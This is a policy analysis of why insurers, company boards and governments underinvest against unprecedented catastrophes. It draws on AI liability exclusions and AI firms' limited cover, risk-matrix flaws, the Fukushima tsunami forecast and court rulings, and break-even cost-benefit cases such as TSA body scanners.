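The histories support the narrower claim that insurers that recognize a danger usually survive it because they limit how much of it they accept. Policy limits protect the nuclear insurers, and cyber policies contain many exclusions and lower limits for catastrophes. If insurers treat AI the same way, recognizing the danger should lead them to offer small amounts of cover and exclude the rest.

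### The AI exclusions of 2026

Most of the insurance that now applies to AI was not written with AI in mind. If a company's AI system gives a client ruinous advice, the company's professional liability policy might pay because it doesn't mention AI. Insurers call this silent coverage. They had the same problem with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya attack, the drug company Merck spent years disputing losses of about $1.4 billion with insurers, and Lloyd's began requiring insurers to state clearly whether their policies covered cyber losses. Trout and colleagues say that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, is silent and unpriced.

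In January 2026, Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, released three optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, which protect businesses that injure people or damage property. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes all three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third applies to injuries and damage from a company's products or finished work.

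The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies. It removes cover for almost any claim connected with the use of AI.

By April 2026, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use the Verisk forms or their own equivalents, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). By mid-year, a review of state filings had found 2,369 generative AI exclusions in 49 states. But a filing only shows that an insurer may use an exclusion, and one filing could affect thousands of policies or none. In July, the Verisk vice president who helped write the forms told Jergler that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

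Exclusions seemed far from universal in September, when *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. Competition may slow the spread of exclusions, since a business that uses AI everywhere has little use for a policy that excludes it. In October, the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty," according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026).

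### How much cover can an AI company buy?

Some insurers do sell cover specifically for AI. Leung and colleagues found 14 such products and policy additions. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has insured companies against an AI model becoming less accurate as conditions change. Armilla's cover, backed by Lloyd's insurers, concentrates on false output and broader AI liability. Coalition helps customers respond to deepfakes. Leung and colleagues relied on public descriptions, including marketing material, so these products may cover less than their sellers suggest.

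The new products mostly cover errors that affect one customer at a time. But Trout and colleagues report that over 80% of business deployments depend on three companies' models, so a single flaw could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. Although their report promotes AI insurance and several of its authors work for insurers and brokers, it recommends that insurers exclude losses from failures at these model companies for now. According to Leung and colleagues, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but can't readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk."

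AI model companies have trouble buying enough cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.3% of a $100 billion disaster, and it would be too little for some ordinary lawsuits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

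In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before a planned sale of shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). Anthropic also said that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) quotes its warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

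Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. They are better evidence about the insurance market, because Anthropic knows what insurers have offered it and has nothing to gain with investors by understating its coverage.

Anthropic could pay for a fairly large disaster itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash on hand at $131 billion. But that money isn't a reserve for accidents, and he estimates that the company has committed about $800 billion to computing power. A smaller company could afford to cover much less.

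### What refusal does to prevention

Having to pay for the harm it causes gives an uninsured company a reason to be careful, but this incentive fails when the possible harm far exceeds its assets. Suppose a company with $1 billion of assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a safeguard costing $10 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an average of $50 million of harm a year. But the company can lose only its $1 billion, so the safeguard would save it an average of $500,000 a year, and it has no financial reason to spend the $10 million.

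Insurance could change this because the company would have to pay for part of the risk every year, before any disaster. The effect depends on how the insurer sets the premium and who pays for the largest losses. The table leaves out capital and expenses.

| Arrangement | Company's yearly saving from the safeguard | Is it worth $10 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $0.5 million | No |
| $50 billion of cover, with a premium that reflects the safeguard | $25.5 million | Yes |
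| $50 billion of cover, with a premium set only by the company's size | $0.5 million | No |
| $5 billion of cover that reflects the safeguard, with a free government backstop for the rest | $2.5 million | No |
| The same, but the government charges for the backstop according to risk | $50 million | Yes |

No insurer sells $50 billion of cover to an AI company. If the company had $300 million of cover, buying the safeguard would lower its premium by only $150,000 a year, so insurance on that scale does almost nothing to encourage companies to prevent catastrophes.

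People who see insurers as private regulators note that they can do more than adjust premiums. An insurer can inspect its customers, refuse to cover careless ones, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter laws. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. Trout and colleagues also credit a project that used data from medical malpractice claims to improve practice, which contributed to a sharp fall in deaths. In nuclear power, insurers inspect each site and can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that the insurers' ratings correlate with the government regulator's reports and with a usually private industry safety index, so the ratings apparently do measure safety. When insurers refuse a risk, society loses these inspections as well as the insurance money.

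Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that cyber insurance gives little reason to expect this from AI insurers. As Trout summarizes their argument, cyber insurers struggle to tell how risky each company is, so they base premiums heavily on things that are easy to check, such as size and industry. A company that improves its security may pay the same as a careless competitor, as in the third row of the table. Other critics have found insurers encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

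The low loss ratios that Trout cites do not refute this criticism. An insurer can collect the right total from its customers while charging careful ones too much and careless ones too little. The insurer stays profitable, but its pricing does nothing to encourage prevention.

Trout concedes that AI insurers will have trouble pricing each company's risk, since nearly all the expertise is inside the AI companies, but argues that insurers can still require precautions. Many cyber insurers already require multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity. A crude premium can also discourage a company from deploying AI as widely, even if it doesn't make each deployment safer. Both points are reasonable, but the first works only if insurers know which precautions prevent catastrophes. They learned the value of multi-factor authentication from many real attacks, and they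 won't have a comparable record for a disaster that has never happened.

### Requiring AI companies to insure

Trout doesn't expect the market to solve the problem unaided, so he proposes that governments require the few companies developing the most advanced models to buy large amounts of cover against specific catastrophes. The companies could leave routine harms to ordinary insurance. He opposes a broad requirement with low limits because companies already lose customers and face lawsuits over everyday failures. He would also forbid a company to meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers only its own risks, because the company would still bear the whole risk.

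He prefers a mutual insurer, which its customers own jointly. If one AI company caused a disaster, the others would help pay for it, so each would have a reason to watch the rest. The mutual could also draw on its members' experts and pay for safety research that no single company wants to fund because its competitors would benefit too.

The American nuclear pool is a useful precedent, but it spreads the cost of an accident over more than 90 reactors. Five AI companies would have to promise about $3.2 billion each to raise the same $16 billion. Judging by Anthropic's finances, the leading companies could afford this. They might find it harder to pay if the accident also frightened investors away from the whole industry. A jointly owned insurer would also know no more than an ordinary one unless the competing companies let it examine their most closely guarded work.

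Insurance also can't cover every AI catastrophe. Trout acknowledges that it works poorly for harms that are widely spread, slow to appear or hard to trace to one company, because the courts handle these poorly too. Nor can it compensate anyone after a disaster that leaves no survivors. An insurer could still require precautions that make such a disaster less likely, but only because the same precautions would also reduce smaller losses that it might have to pay.

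Trout and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds and government backstops for losses that exceed a mutual's limit but fall short of ending civilization. Governments have often taken on risks that insurers refused, as the United States did for the makers of the swine flu vaccine in 1976. A backstop can keep a useful industry going and guarantee that victims receive some compensation. It can also remove much of the reason to prevent the disaster, because the company and its insurer keep all the savings from skipping a precaution while taxpayers bear most of the added risk.

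The terrorism backstop creates less of this problem because airlines and property owners can make their aircraft and buildings safer but don't carry out the attacks. AI companies decide what to build, how thoroughly to test it and when to release it, so free protection for them would do more damage. Even an unwritten expectation of a bailout can have this effect. Trout thinks a well-designed backstop could make companies pay in advance for the risks they impose on others, much as a pollution tax does. The government would have to set a premium for a catastrophe that private insurers had declined to price. He suggests prediction markets might help, but says they need considerable work before a government could rely on them.

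## How do company boards and risk committees decide?

A company that can't buy insurance against a disaster can still pay to prevent it. Suppose an engineer at a company worth $100 billion describes a kind of accident that has never happened. The accident has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would do $1 trillion of harm, bankrupting the company. A safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve that chance.

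Large companies usually have a standard process for proposals to spend money on a risk. It starts with the risk register, a list of dangers that gives each one a score and a responsible manager. Departments fill the register largely from past incidents and audits, so a danger with no precedent may never appear there. If it does, the risk staff score its likelihood and impact, then compare the result with the company's risk appetite, which is how much risk the board has said it will accept. A risk committee spends most of its time on the dangers that exceed this limit. Anything the committee supports then has to compete for money with new products, factories and dividends.

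A company can stop considering an accident with no precedent at any of these stages. The finance department can compare two factories by their forecast revenue, but the safeguard's best possible result is that nothing happens. Boards did pay to fix the year-2000 computer problem in advance, but in that case engineers could show them the faulty code. The company may well drop the engineer's accident when somebody scores it, long before the budget meeting.

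### Scoring risks on a matrix

Companies often score risks on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. People recommend these grids especially when there is little or no data, according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021). JPT, an oil industry journal, published a review of 30 papers that promoted the grids as best practice.

Suppose the company scores likelihood from 1 (less than 1% a year) to 5 (more than 50%), with 4 covering 10% to 50%. It scores impact from 1 (less than $1 million) to 5 (more than $1 billion), with 3 covering $10 million to $100 million. It then multiplies the two to get the overall score. The table compares the engineer's accident with the failure of a supplier, counting only losses to the company.

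| Risk | Annual probability | Loss to the company | Likelihood × impact | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier failure | 12% | $12 million | 4 × 3 = 12 | $1.4 million |
| Unprecedented accident | 0.1% | $100 billion | 1 × 5 = 5 | $100 million |

The matrix ranks the supplier failure above the accident, although the accident's expected loss is about 70 times larger. If the board accepts any risk that scores below 10, the committee may never discuss the accident. The safeguard also seems to have no effect, because halving the accident's probability to 0.05% leaves its score at 5.

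The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in 2008 that such errors come from the grids themselves and not only from careless scoring. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, sometimes less than 10%. Matrices rank risks worst when the more likely risks carry smaller losses. Suppose a simple matrix treats any chance above 50% as high and any loss above $50 million as large. A 65% chance of losing $10 million gets a medium rating, because the chance is high and the loss is small. A 38% chance of losing $37 million gets a low rating, because the chance is low and the loss is small. But the expected loss is $6.5 million for the first risk and about $14 million for the second. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's results, notes that more likely risks quite commonly carry smaller losses, and that a company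 facing this pattern may do better by ranking its risks at random.

Careful design can't fully solve the problem. Cox required only that every danger with the top rating be worse than every danger with the bottom rating. He proved that a matrix can meet this condition only if nothing in its lowest likelihood band gets the top rating, whatever the impact. That band runs down to zero, so it includes some dangers with almost no expected loss. Unprecedented disasters will often be in the same band, so a matrix that meets the condition can't give them the top rating either. A company can avoid this problem by recording the estimated probability range and the loss instead of a score. The committee can then also calculate a break-even probability.

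### Risks that the standard process misses

Better scoring doesn't help with a risk that nobody has listed. Risk management researchers Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes argued in 2012 that companies need different approaches for different kinds of risk. As James Martin summarizes their article, they separate preventable risks from those a company takes as part of its strategy and those that come from outside. Rules work for only some of these. In *Risk Management*, Kaplan and Mikes (2016) used seven case studies to show how risk staff can help by questioning managers closely, ranking risks with them and helping to decide where the money goes.

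Kaplan and Leonard (2020) warn in *Novel Risks* that the routine process can do harm by leading managers to believe they have dealt with the company's dangers when they have dealt only with the familiar ones. According to NC State's *Imagining Unimaginable Risks*, Kaplan, Leonard and Mikes count a risk as novel if people can hardly imagine it, if it seems too improbable to plan for, or if it is unprecedented in size. They advise companies to look for anomalies, appoint "chief worry officers" and prepare teams that can respond quickly.

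This is sensible advice for a crisis that builds over days or weeks, and investigating anomalies can uncover near misses. It helps the engineer less, who has already imagined the accident and needs $200 million a year before anything goes wrong. A response team can do little about an accident that does most of its damage in the first hour.

### What shareholders have to lose

Suppose the committee calculates expected losses instead of using the matrix. The safeguard would prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year, well above its $200 million cost. But the company can lose only the $100 billion it is worth, so the safeguard would save its shareholders an average of $50 million a year. A board acting only for them would refuse to pay for it.

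| | Largest possible loss | Yearly benefit of the safeguard | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 trillion | $500 million | 0.04% a year |
| Shareholders | $100 billion | $50 million | 0.4% a year |

Like the uninsured company in the earlier example, this one is judgment-proof, or unable to pay for all the harm it might cause. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this problem in 1986. Better evidence would not remove it, because even if everyone agreed that the accident had a 0.1% chance each year, the safeguard would be worth its cost to society but not to the shareholders. The gap narrows as the company's value rises, and at $400 billion the safeguard would just break even for shareholders.

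Shareholders may want more protection than this if they also own shares in other companies that the accident would damage. Executives may want it because they care about the victims or their own reputations. But a board that considers only the company's value will ignore these motives.

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima nuclear plant, shows how far a company's liability can exceed the value of its shares. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator liable for accident damage even if it was not at fault. By January 2026, TEPCO expected to pay 13.67 trillion yen in compensation for the 2011 disaster, while Japan IR's *Certification of Revision of the Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026) puts the value of its shares at about 1 trillion yen. The comparison exaggerates the problem because the accident itself lowered the share price, but the state still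 had to advance money for the compensation. In November 2026, Japan's Board of Audit calculated that the state would recover its money in fiscal 2050 at the earliest, or about 15 years later if the share price did not rise (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026).

### The duty of oversight

Shareholders can also sue directors. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where courts have held since the 1996 *Caremark* case that directors must make an effort to oversee their company. Shareholders seldom win these cases because they have to show bad faith. According to the law firm Goodwin (2019), this means proving that the directors knew they were not doing their jobs or ignored red flags.

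In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a claim to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. Three customers had died in a listeria outbreak, and the company had recalled all its products. Willkie (2019) reports that the board had no food safety committee. The shareholders alleged that the company had received increasingly serious food safety warnings, and Mondaq notes that there was no record of the board discussing them. JD Supra explains that managers decided whether to raise the subject with the board, which the court considered inadequate for something so central to the business. The directors argued that Blue Bell had followed food regulations. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court replied that this didn't show that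 the board itself was monitoring safety.

In 2021, a Delaware court let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had failed to respond properly to the first crash. The directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle the case.

A board can meet this duty without buying any safeguards. Directors must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to set up a reasonable system for monitoring the most important dangers, according to the *Marchand* ruling as quoted by Jones Day. Suppose the engineer's board hears about the possible accident every quarter, discusses the $200 million safeguard and records its reasons for not buying it. If the accident then happened, shareholders would find it very hard to prove bad faith. A board that had bought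 the safeguard but kept no minutes might have more trouble defending itself.

Documenting a danger can still lead to prevention, because a director who reads about it may ask what reducing it would cost. But shareholders can later accuse the directors of ignoring a written warning, which may discourage managers from recording speculative dangers. Contaminated food and plane crashes have long histories. It is less clear what a court would expect of directors after a new kind of accident, when there were no regulations to break and no earlier failures to notice.

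The duty also doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem. Shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf and recover the company's losses, so the law gives directors a reason to protect the company's value but not to consider harm to everyone else.

### The Fukushima forecast

In 2002, Japan's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, published a forecast by leading seismologists for the Japan Trench, which runs along the country's northeastern coast. Three earthquakes along the trench had caused exceptional tsunamis in the previous 400 years, but none was off Fukushima. The seismologists reasoned that another could happen anywhere along the trench because its structure was much the same throughout. They put the chance of one within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any given stretch of about 200 kilometers. Whether such an earthquake off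 Fukushima had a precedent therefore depended on whether the trench was treated as one region.

According to the Tokyo High Court judgment published by Courts of Japan, the Cabinet Office's disaster staff would have preferred not to release the forecast. They questioned whether anyone should invest heavily in protection against an earthquake in a place with no record of one, and they persuaded the Headquarters to add a warning about the limited data. In 2003, the Headquarters rated the reliability of the forecast's location and probability as C on a scale from A to D.

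In August 2002, the nuclear regulator asked TEPCO to calculate the height of the tsunami that such an earthquake would cause at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. A TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes. The regulator eventually let the company treat the forecast as one possibility in a long-term research project.

In 2006, the regulator ordered new safety reviews, and TEPCO's civil engineers concluded that they could no longer leave out the forecast. They commissioned a calculation that modeled an earthquake off Fukushima like the one that had struck farther north in 1896. The result, in March 2008, was a maximum tsunami height of 15.7 meters. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 meters above sea level, and TEPCO had prepared for a tsunami of less than 6 meters.

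On June 10, 2008, the engineers presented the result to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. Keeping the water out would take a wall about 10 meters high on ground 10 meters above sea level, or a lower wall with an offshore breakwater. They told him that the seismologists had given no clear evidence for the forecast but that nobody could rule it out. Their main reason for building was that they expected the regulator's reviewers to insist on it. Muto asked for more information. That summer he decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the question before TEPCO committed to any defenses. His staff expected the study to take about three years, during which TEPCO would keep using its older method.

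The tsunami came on March 11, 2011, before the study was complete. It flooded the reactor buildings and cut off their power, and three reactors melted down.

Paying for further study is reasonable if the results could change the decision and action against the danger can wait. But in this case there was little sign that the experts would soon agree. In 2004, six seismologists gave an average weight of 60% to the view that such earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench. In 2008, eight seismologists gave it 67.5%, but more than two-fifths of that weight was for a version with weaker earthquakes in the south.

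TEPCO could also have taken cheaper steps while it waited. Japan Atomic Power, which ran the Tokai No. 2 plant farther down the coast, began work in December 2008 on flood doors, barriers and an embankment made from leftover soil. The High Court judged the doors inadequate to make the buildings watertight, but the company had been willing to pay for some protection before the experts agreed, even though it had not accepted the forecast as established.

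The Onagawa plant, north of Fukushima and closer to the earthquake, survived the tsunami with its reactors safely shut down. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it nearly 15 meters above the sea, although early estimates of the largest likely tsunami were only about 3 meters. But by 2008 Tohoku Electric was no more willing than TEPCO to accept the forecast in full, and it supported TEPCO's plan to wait. Onagawa was safer because its designers had allowed a large margin when they chose the site, whereas TEPCO would have had to add that margin to a working plant.

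TEPCO's top executives heard about the danger at a meeting in February 2009, when one manager mentioned that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 meters was possible. Nobody asked what this was based on. The warning had no effect, even though it had reached the top of the company, as the Delaware courts would want.

### Two rulings on the same forecast

TEPCO's shareholders sued five former executives on the company's behalf. In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay 13.32 trillion yen, or $97 billion, as Fortune (2022) reported. The court held that the four could have recognized the danger and should have ordered defenses promptly, and that the defenses would very probably have prevented the accident. It excused the fifth because by 2010, when he should have acted, it was too late for defenses to help.

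The Tokyo High Court overturned the decision in June 2025, ruling that the forecast was not reliable enough to require action. Three months earlier, Japan's Supreme Court had upheld the acquittal of Muto and another executive on criminal charges, according to CNIC's *News Watch*.

The High Court reasoned that if a tsunami above 10 meters was likely enough to oblige the directors to act, they would have had to order a shutdown rather than let the reactors run for the years it would take to build a wall. TEPCO's two Fukushima plants supplied about 23% of the electricity in its region, so the directors would have needed evidence strong enough to convince regulators, local governments and customers facing higher prices. The C grades, the division among seismologists and the lack of urgency even among the engineers who wanted the wall all counted against the forecast.

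The court's figures allow a rough estimate of the break-even probability, which the court did not calculate. Replacing the two plants' output of about 66 billion kilowatt-hours with power from fossil fuels would have cost an extra 400 billion to 700 billion yen a year. If the shutdown prevented a loss of 13.3 trillion yen, it would break even only if the accident had a 3% to 5% chance each year. Assuming flood doors and sealed buildings would have cost 1 billion yen a year and halved the chance of the accident, they would have broken even at an annual chance of about 0.015%. The table compares both options with three estimates from the judgment.

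| Estimate | Annual probability | Enough for flood doors? | Enough for a shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO's 2004 hazard study, for a 10-meter tsunami | Just under 0.001% | No | No |
| A second study, delivered after the accident | Just under 0.01% | Not quite | No |
| The 2002 forecast, for one stretch of the trench | About 0.2% | Yes | No |

The last figure is too high for this purpose, because not every such earthquake would send a 10-meter tsunami to the plant. Even so, the case for flood doors depended on which of the three estimates one trusted, but none of them came close to justifying a shutdown. The High Court treated a shutdown as the only adequate response, and so set a standard of evidence that hardly any tsunami forecast could meet.

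The court rejected the cheaper option because nuclear operators before the accident relied mainly on keeping water off the site, and it did not believe that any of them would have trusted sealed buildings alone against water several meters deep. It also found that defenses ordered in 2008 had no realistic prospect of being ready by March 2011. A court can reasonably require more evidence before ordering four people to pay $97 billion than a committee needs before buying flood doors. But a company that applies the court's standard to its own budget will almost never pay for protection against something unprecedented.

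People who fled the accident have also sued the government for failing to order defenses. The Tokyo High Court rejected one such claim in January 2024 because the evidence did not show that an order would have prevented the accident, whether or not the tsunami was foreseeable, according to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Justice. An Osaka court rejected another on similar grounds in September 2026, Xinhua reported (Zhang, 2026). In the expected-loss test, the evacuees failed to prove that r was high enough, whereas TEPCO's shareholders had failed to prove that p was.

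Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, objected that the 2025 ruling means nobody can ever be liable for neglecting safety, since tsunamis are still impossible to predict. IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* reports that the shareholders planned to appeal. The High Court did not expect predictions to become much more precise, but it wrote that after Fukushima, directors of nuclear companies should have a duty to protect against another accident based on less specific warnings than the court had required for the first.

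## How do government budget processes decide?

A government can justify spending on protection that a company would reject, because it can count the harm to everyone and not only the losses to shareholders. But an official who wants the money has to persuade several groups in turn, and each asks for different evidence.

Suppose an official at a US agency wants $200 million a year for the measure in the earlier examples, which would halve the chance of a $100 billion disaster. The table shows how the request moves through the budget process.

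| Step | Who decides | What the official has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The agency's analysts | A severe but plausible scenario |
| Agency request | The agency's leaders | That the danger is the agency's job and matters more than its other programs |
| President's budget | The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | That the request fits within the agency's total and will achieve something |
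| Authorization | Committees of Congress | A legal basis for the program and an estimate of its cost to the government |
| Appropriation | Appropriations subcommittees | That the measure deserves money this year more than the other programs they fund |

The process takes about a year and a half. The law generally doesn't require anyone, at any step, to show that the measure would prevent more expected loss than it costs. Congress may fund a measure that fails this test or reject one that passes it easily.

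The rules are stricter when the government wants somebody else to pay. An agency that orders airlines or chemical plants to protect themselves has to write a regulation. If the regulation is significant, a White House office reviews its cost-benefit analysis and decides whether to approve the regulation, as Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) explains.

### The US rules for cost-benefit analysis

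OMB tells agencies how to do these analyses in Circular A-4, which it issued in 2003. Agencies should put a money value on a regulation's benefits if they can. If they can't, the circular recommends using break-even analysis to see how large those benefits would have to be to equal the regulation's costs.

The November 2023 version of the Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-4* discusses a problem typical of unprecedented risks, where an agency can estimate the damage from a catastrophe but not how much a regulation would change its probability. In that case, the agency can calculate how large a reduction in probability would justify the regulation's cost.

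The 2023 version also explains how to handle two unknowns at once. In its example, a pollution rule costs $200 million a year and prevents deaths worth $190 million, so its other benefits have to be worth at least $10 million. The pollution makes 100,000 people ill for an average of two days a year, but nobody knows how many of those 200,000 sick days the rule would prevent or what each is worth. The rule would break even if it prevented half of them and each was worth $100, or if it prevented a tenth and each was worth $500.

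For a catastrophe, the two unknowns are often its probability and the fraction of that probability the measure would remove. The $200 million measure breaks even when the product of the two is 0.2%, for example if it halves a 0.4% annual chance or removes a tenth of a 2% annual chance. Officials who disagree about both numbers may still agree that their product is well above or below 0.2%.

On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to withdraw the new version and bring back the 2003 text (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). OMB did so in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie). OMB's director, Russell Vought, then restored the 1992 version of the companion guidance on federal programs (Vought, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025).

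The change removed the passage about catastrophes but kept break-even analysis, which was already in the 2003 text. It also restored the older advice that agencies might defer a decision while they collected more data. Legal Planet had criticized the 2003 guidance as vague about harms whose probability nobody can quantify, and possibly out of date even when OMB wrote it.

The 2023 version also used a lower discount rate, 2%, while the 2003 text uses 3% and 7%. A benefit a century away counts for more than twice as much at 2% as at 3%, and about 120 times as much as at 7%. The change matters for a measure that costs money now and protects people decades later, but it makes little difference to airport security, where each year's spending mostly buys that year's protection.

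Trump's order also included a "ten-for-one" rule, which requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one. A safety regulation that passes the break-even test may therefore still be hard to issue.

### Break-even analysis for body scanners

On Christmas Day 2009, a passenger on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit tried and failed to set off a bomb hidden in his underwear. The explosive wasn't metallic, so a metal detector could not have found it. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, had begun installing body scanners the year before and later cited the failed attack to defend them.

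The Transportation Security Administration's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016) puts the cost of the scanners at $2.15 billion from 2008 to 2017, or about $205 million a year. To break even, the scanners would have to prevent one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years, depending on the size of the aircraft. These figures imply a direct loss of about $1.1 billion to $4.8 billion per attack. If the scanners stopped only half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, terrorists would have to attempt one every 2.6 to 12 years for the scanners to break even.

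TSA used break-even analysis because it could not quantify the scanners' benefits. It left out indirect losses, such as the harm to the economy if people stopped flying. If these were nine times as large as the direct losses, the scanners would have to prevent only one attack every 52 to 235 years to break even. The calculation can't show whether attacks are common enough for the scanners to break even, with or without indirect losses.

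The analysis also came too late to affect most of the spending. The Senate's appropriations committee encouraged TSA to use more scanners in 2008, and a court ruled in 2011 that the agency should have asked for public comment. When TSA published its proposal in 2013, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, complained that the proposal contained no estimate of the benefits and no break-even analysis. Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013), in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, told the agency that independent studies had found the scanners worth far less than they cost, even assuming they worked.

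TSA needed a break-even analysis to defend its scanner rule, but not to get money for the scanners. It added the analysis to the final rule in 2016. By the end of 2014, the scanners had already cost $1.44 billion, two-thirds of the total, according to *Department of Homeland Security, Transportation Security Administration* (2016), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

Some agencies do even less. In January 2025, the Coast Guard issued cybersecurity rules for shipping that would cost about $139 million a year. It told GAO that it could not quantify the benefits, and described them in words instead.

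### How many attacks would justify the spending?

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, applied the break-even test to the increase in US domestic security spending after September 11. They concluded that, to break even, the extra spending would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year like the failed 2010 Times Square car bombing, or more than four a day.

Their inputs, given in an article on Nieman Watchdog, were $75 billion a year in added federal, state and local spending and a loss of $100 million per attack. Preventing 750 attacks a year would cover that cost. The higher figure of 1,667 apparently allows for attacks that get through, since 750 is 45% of it.

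This is strong evidence that the spending was not worthwhile as a defense against car bombs, but much weaker evidence about attacks of a kind that has never happened. The table shows the same calculation for larger losses, still assuming that the spending stops 45% of attacks.

| Loss per attack | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 million, as in Times Square | 1,667 a year |
| $80 billion, the damage on September 11 | 2 a year |
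| $1 trillion | 1 every 6 years |
| $5 trillion | 1 every 30 years |

Someone defending the budget could therefore point to the danger of a nuclear bomb in a large city, but they would have to identify the part of the $75 billion that works against nuclear weapons and test that part alone. Guards who might stop a car bomb may have no effect on a smuggled nuclear weapon, so the 45% almost certainly doesn't apply to both. Stewart and Mueller's later study of aviation evaluated defenses individually, so it could support a second cockpit barrier while rejecting the air marshals.

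Politicians may pay for weak measures because they fear being blamed if an attack succeeds. Mueller and Stewart think this fear is exaggerated, because voters have often accepted a restrained response to terrorism.

### The UK National Risk Register

The British government regularly publishes a list of the most serious dangers facing the country. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out in July and is the public version of a classified assessment. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), also from the government, explains the method and gives totals of 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

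For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Outside experts challenge their work. The officials score the scenario's impact from 1 to 5 and put its likelihood in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, or above 25%. The likelihood covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only the next two for deliberate attacks, because such threats can change faster.

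This method gives planners a starting point even when an event has no precedent. Great Britain has never had a nationwide power failure, but the register lists one as a catastrophic risk with a low likelihood. Officials updated it with lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Another scenario is a pandemic of "disease X", an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill. The register puts its likelihood at 5% to 25% over five years.

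The bands are too wide to settle many spending decisions. The $200 million measure breaks even at 0.4% a year, or about 2% over five years, which falls inside the 1% to 5% band, so a risk in that band may or may not justify the measure. As on a company's risk matrix, the lowest band runs down to zero, so a risk of one in 600 gets the same score as one in a billion. Attacks are also hard to compare with accidents because the two are scored over different periods. A 2% chance of an attack over two years is about 1% a year, while a 2% chance of an accident over five years is about 0.4% a year, but both get the same score.

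If losses have a fat tail, officials who exclude extreme scenarios as too unlikely may leave out most of the expected loss.

In 2024, Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19 criticized planners for relying too heavily on a single worst-case scenario, an influenza pandemic, and for concentrating on coping with the deaths instead of preventing them. The 2017 risk register listed other new infectious diseases separately, with an expected death toll of no more than about 100. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. The inquiry recommended considering a range of scenarios for each danger.

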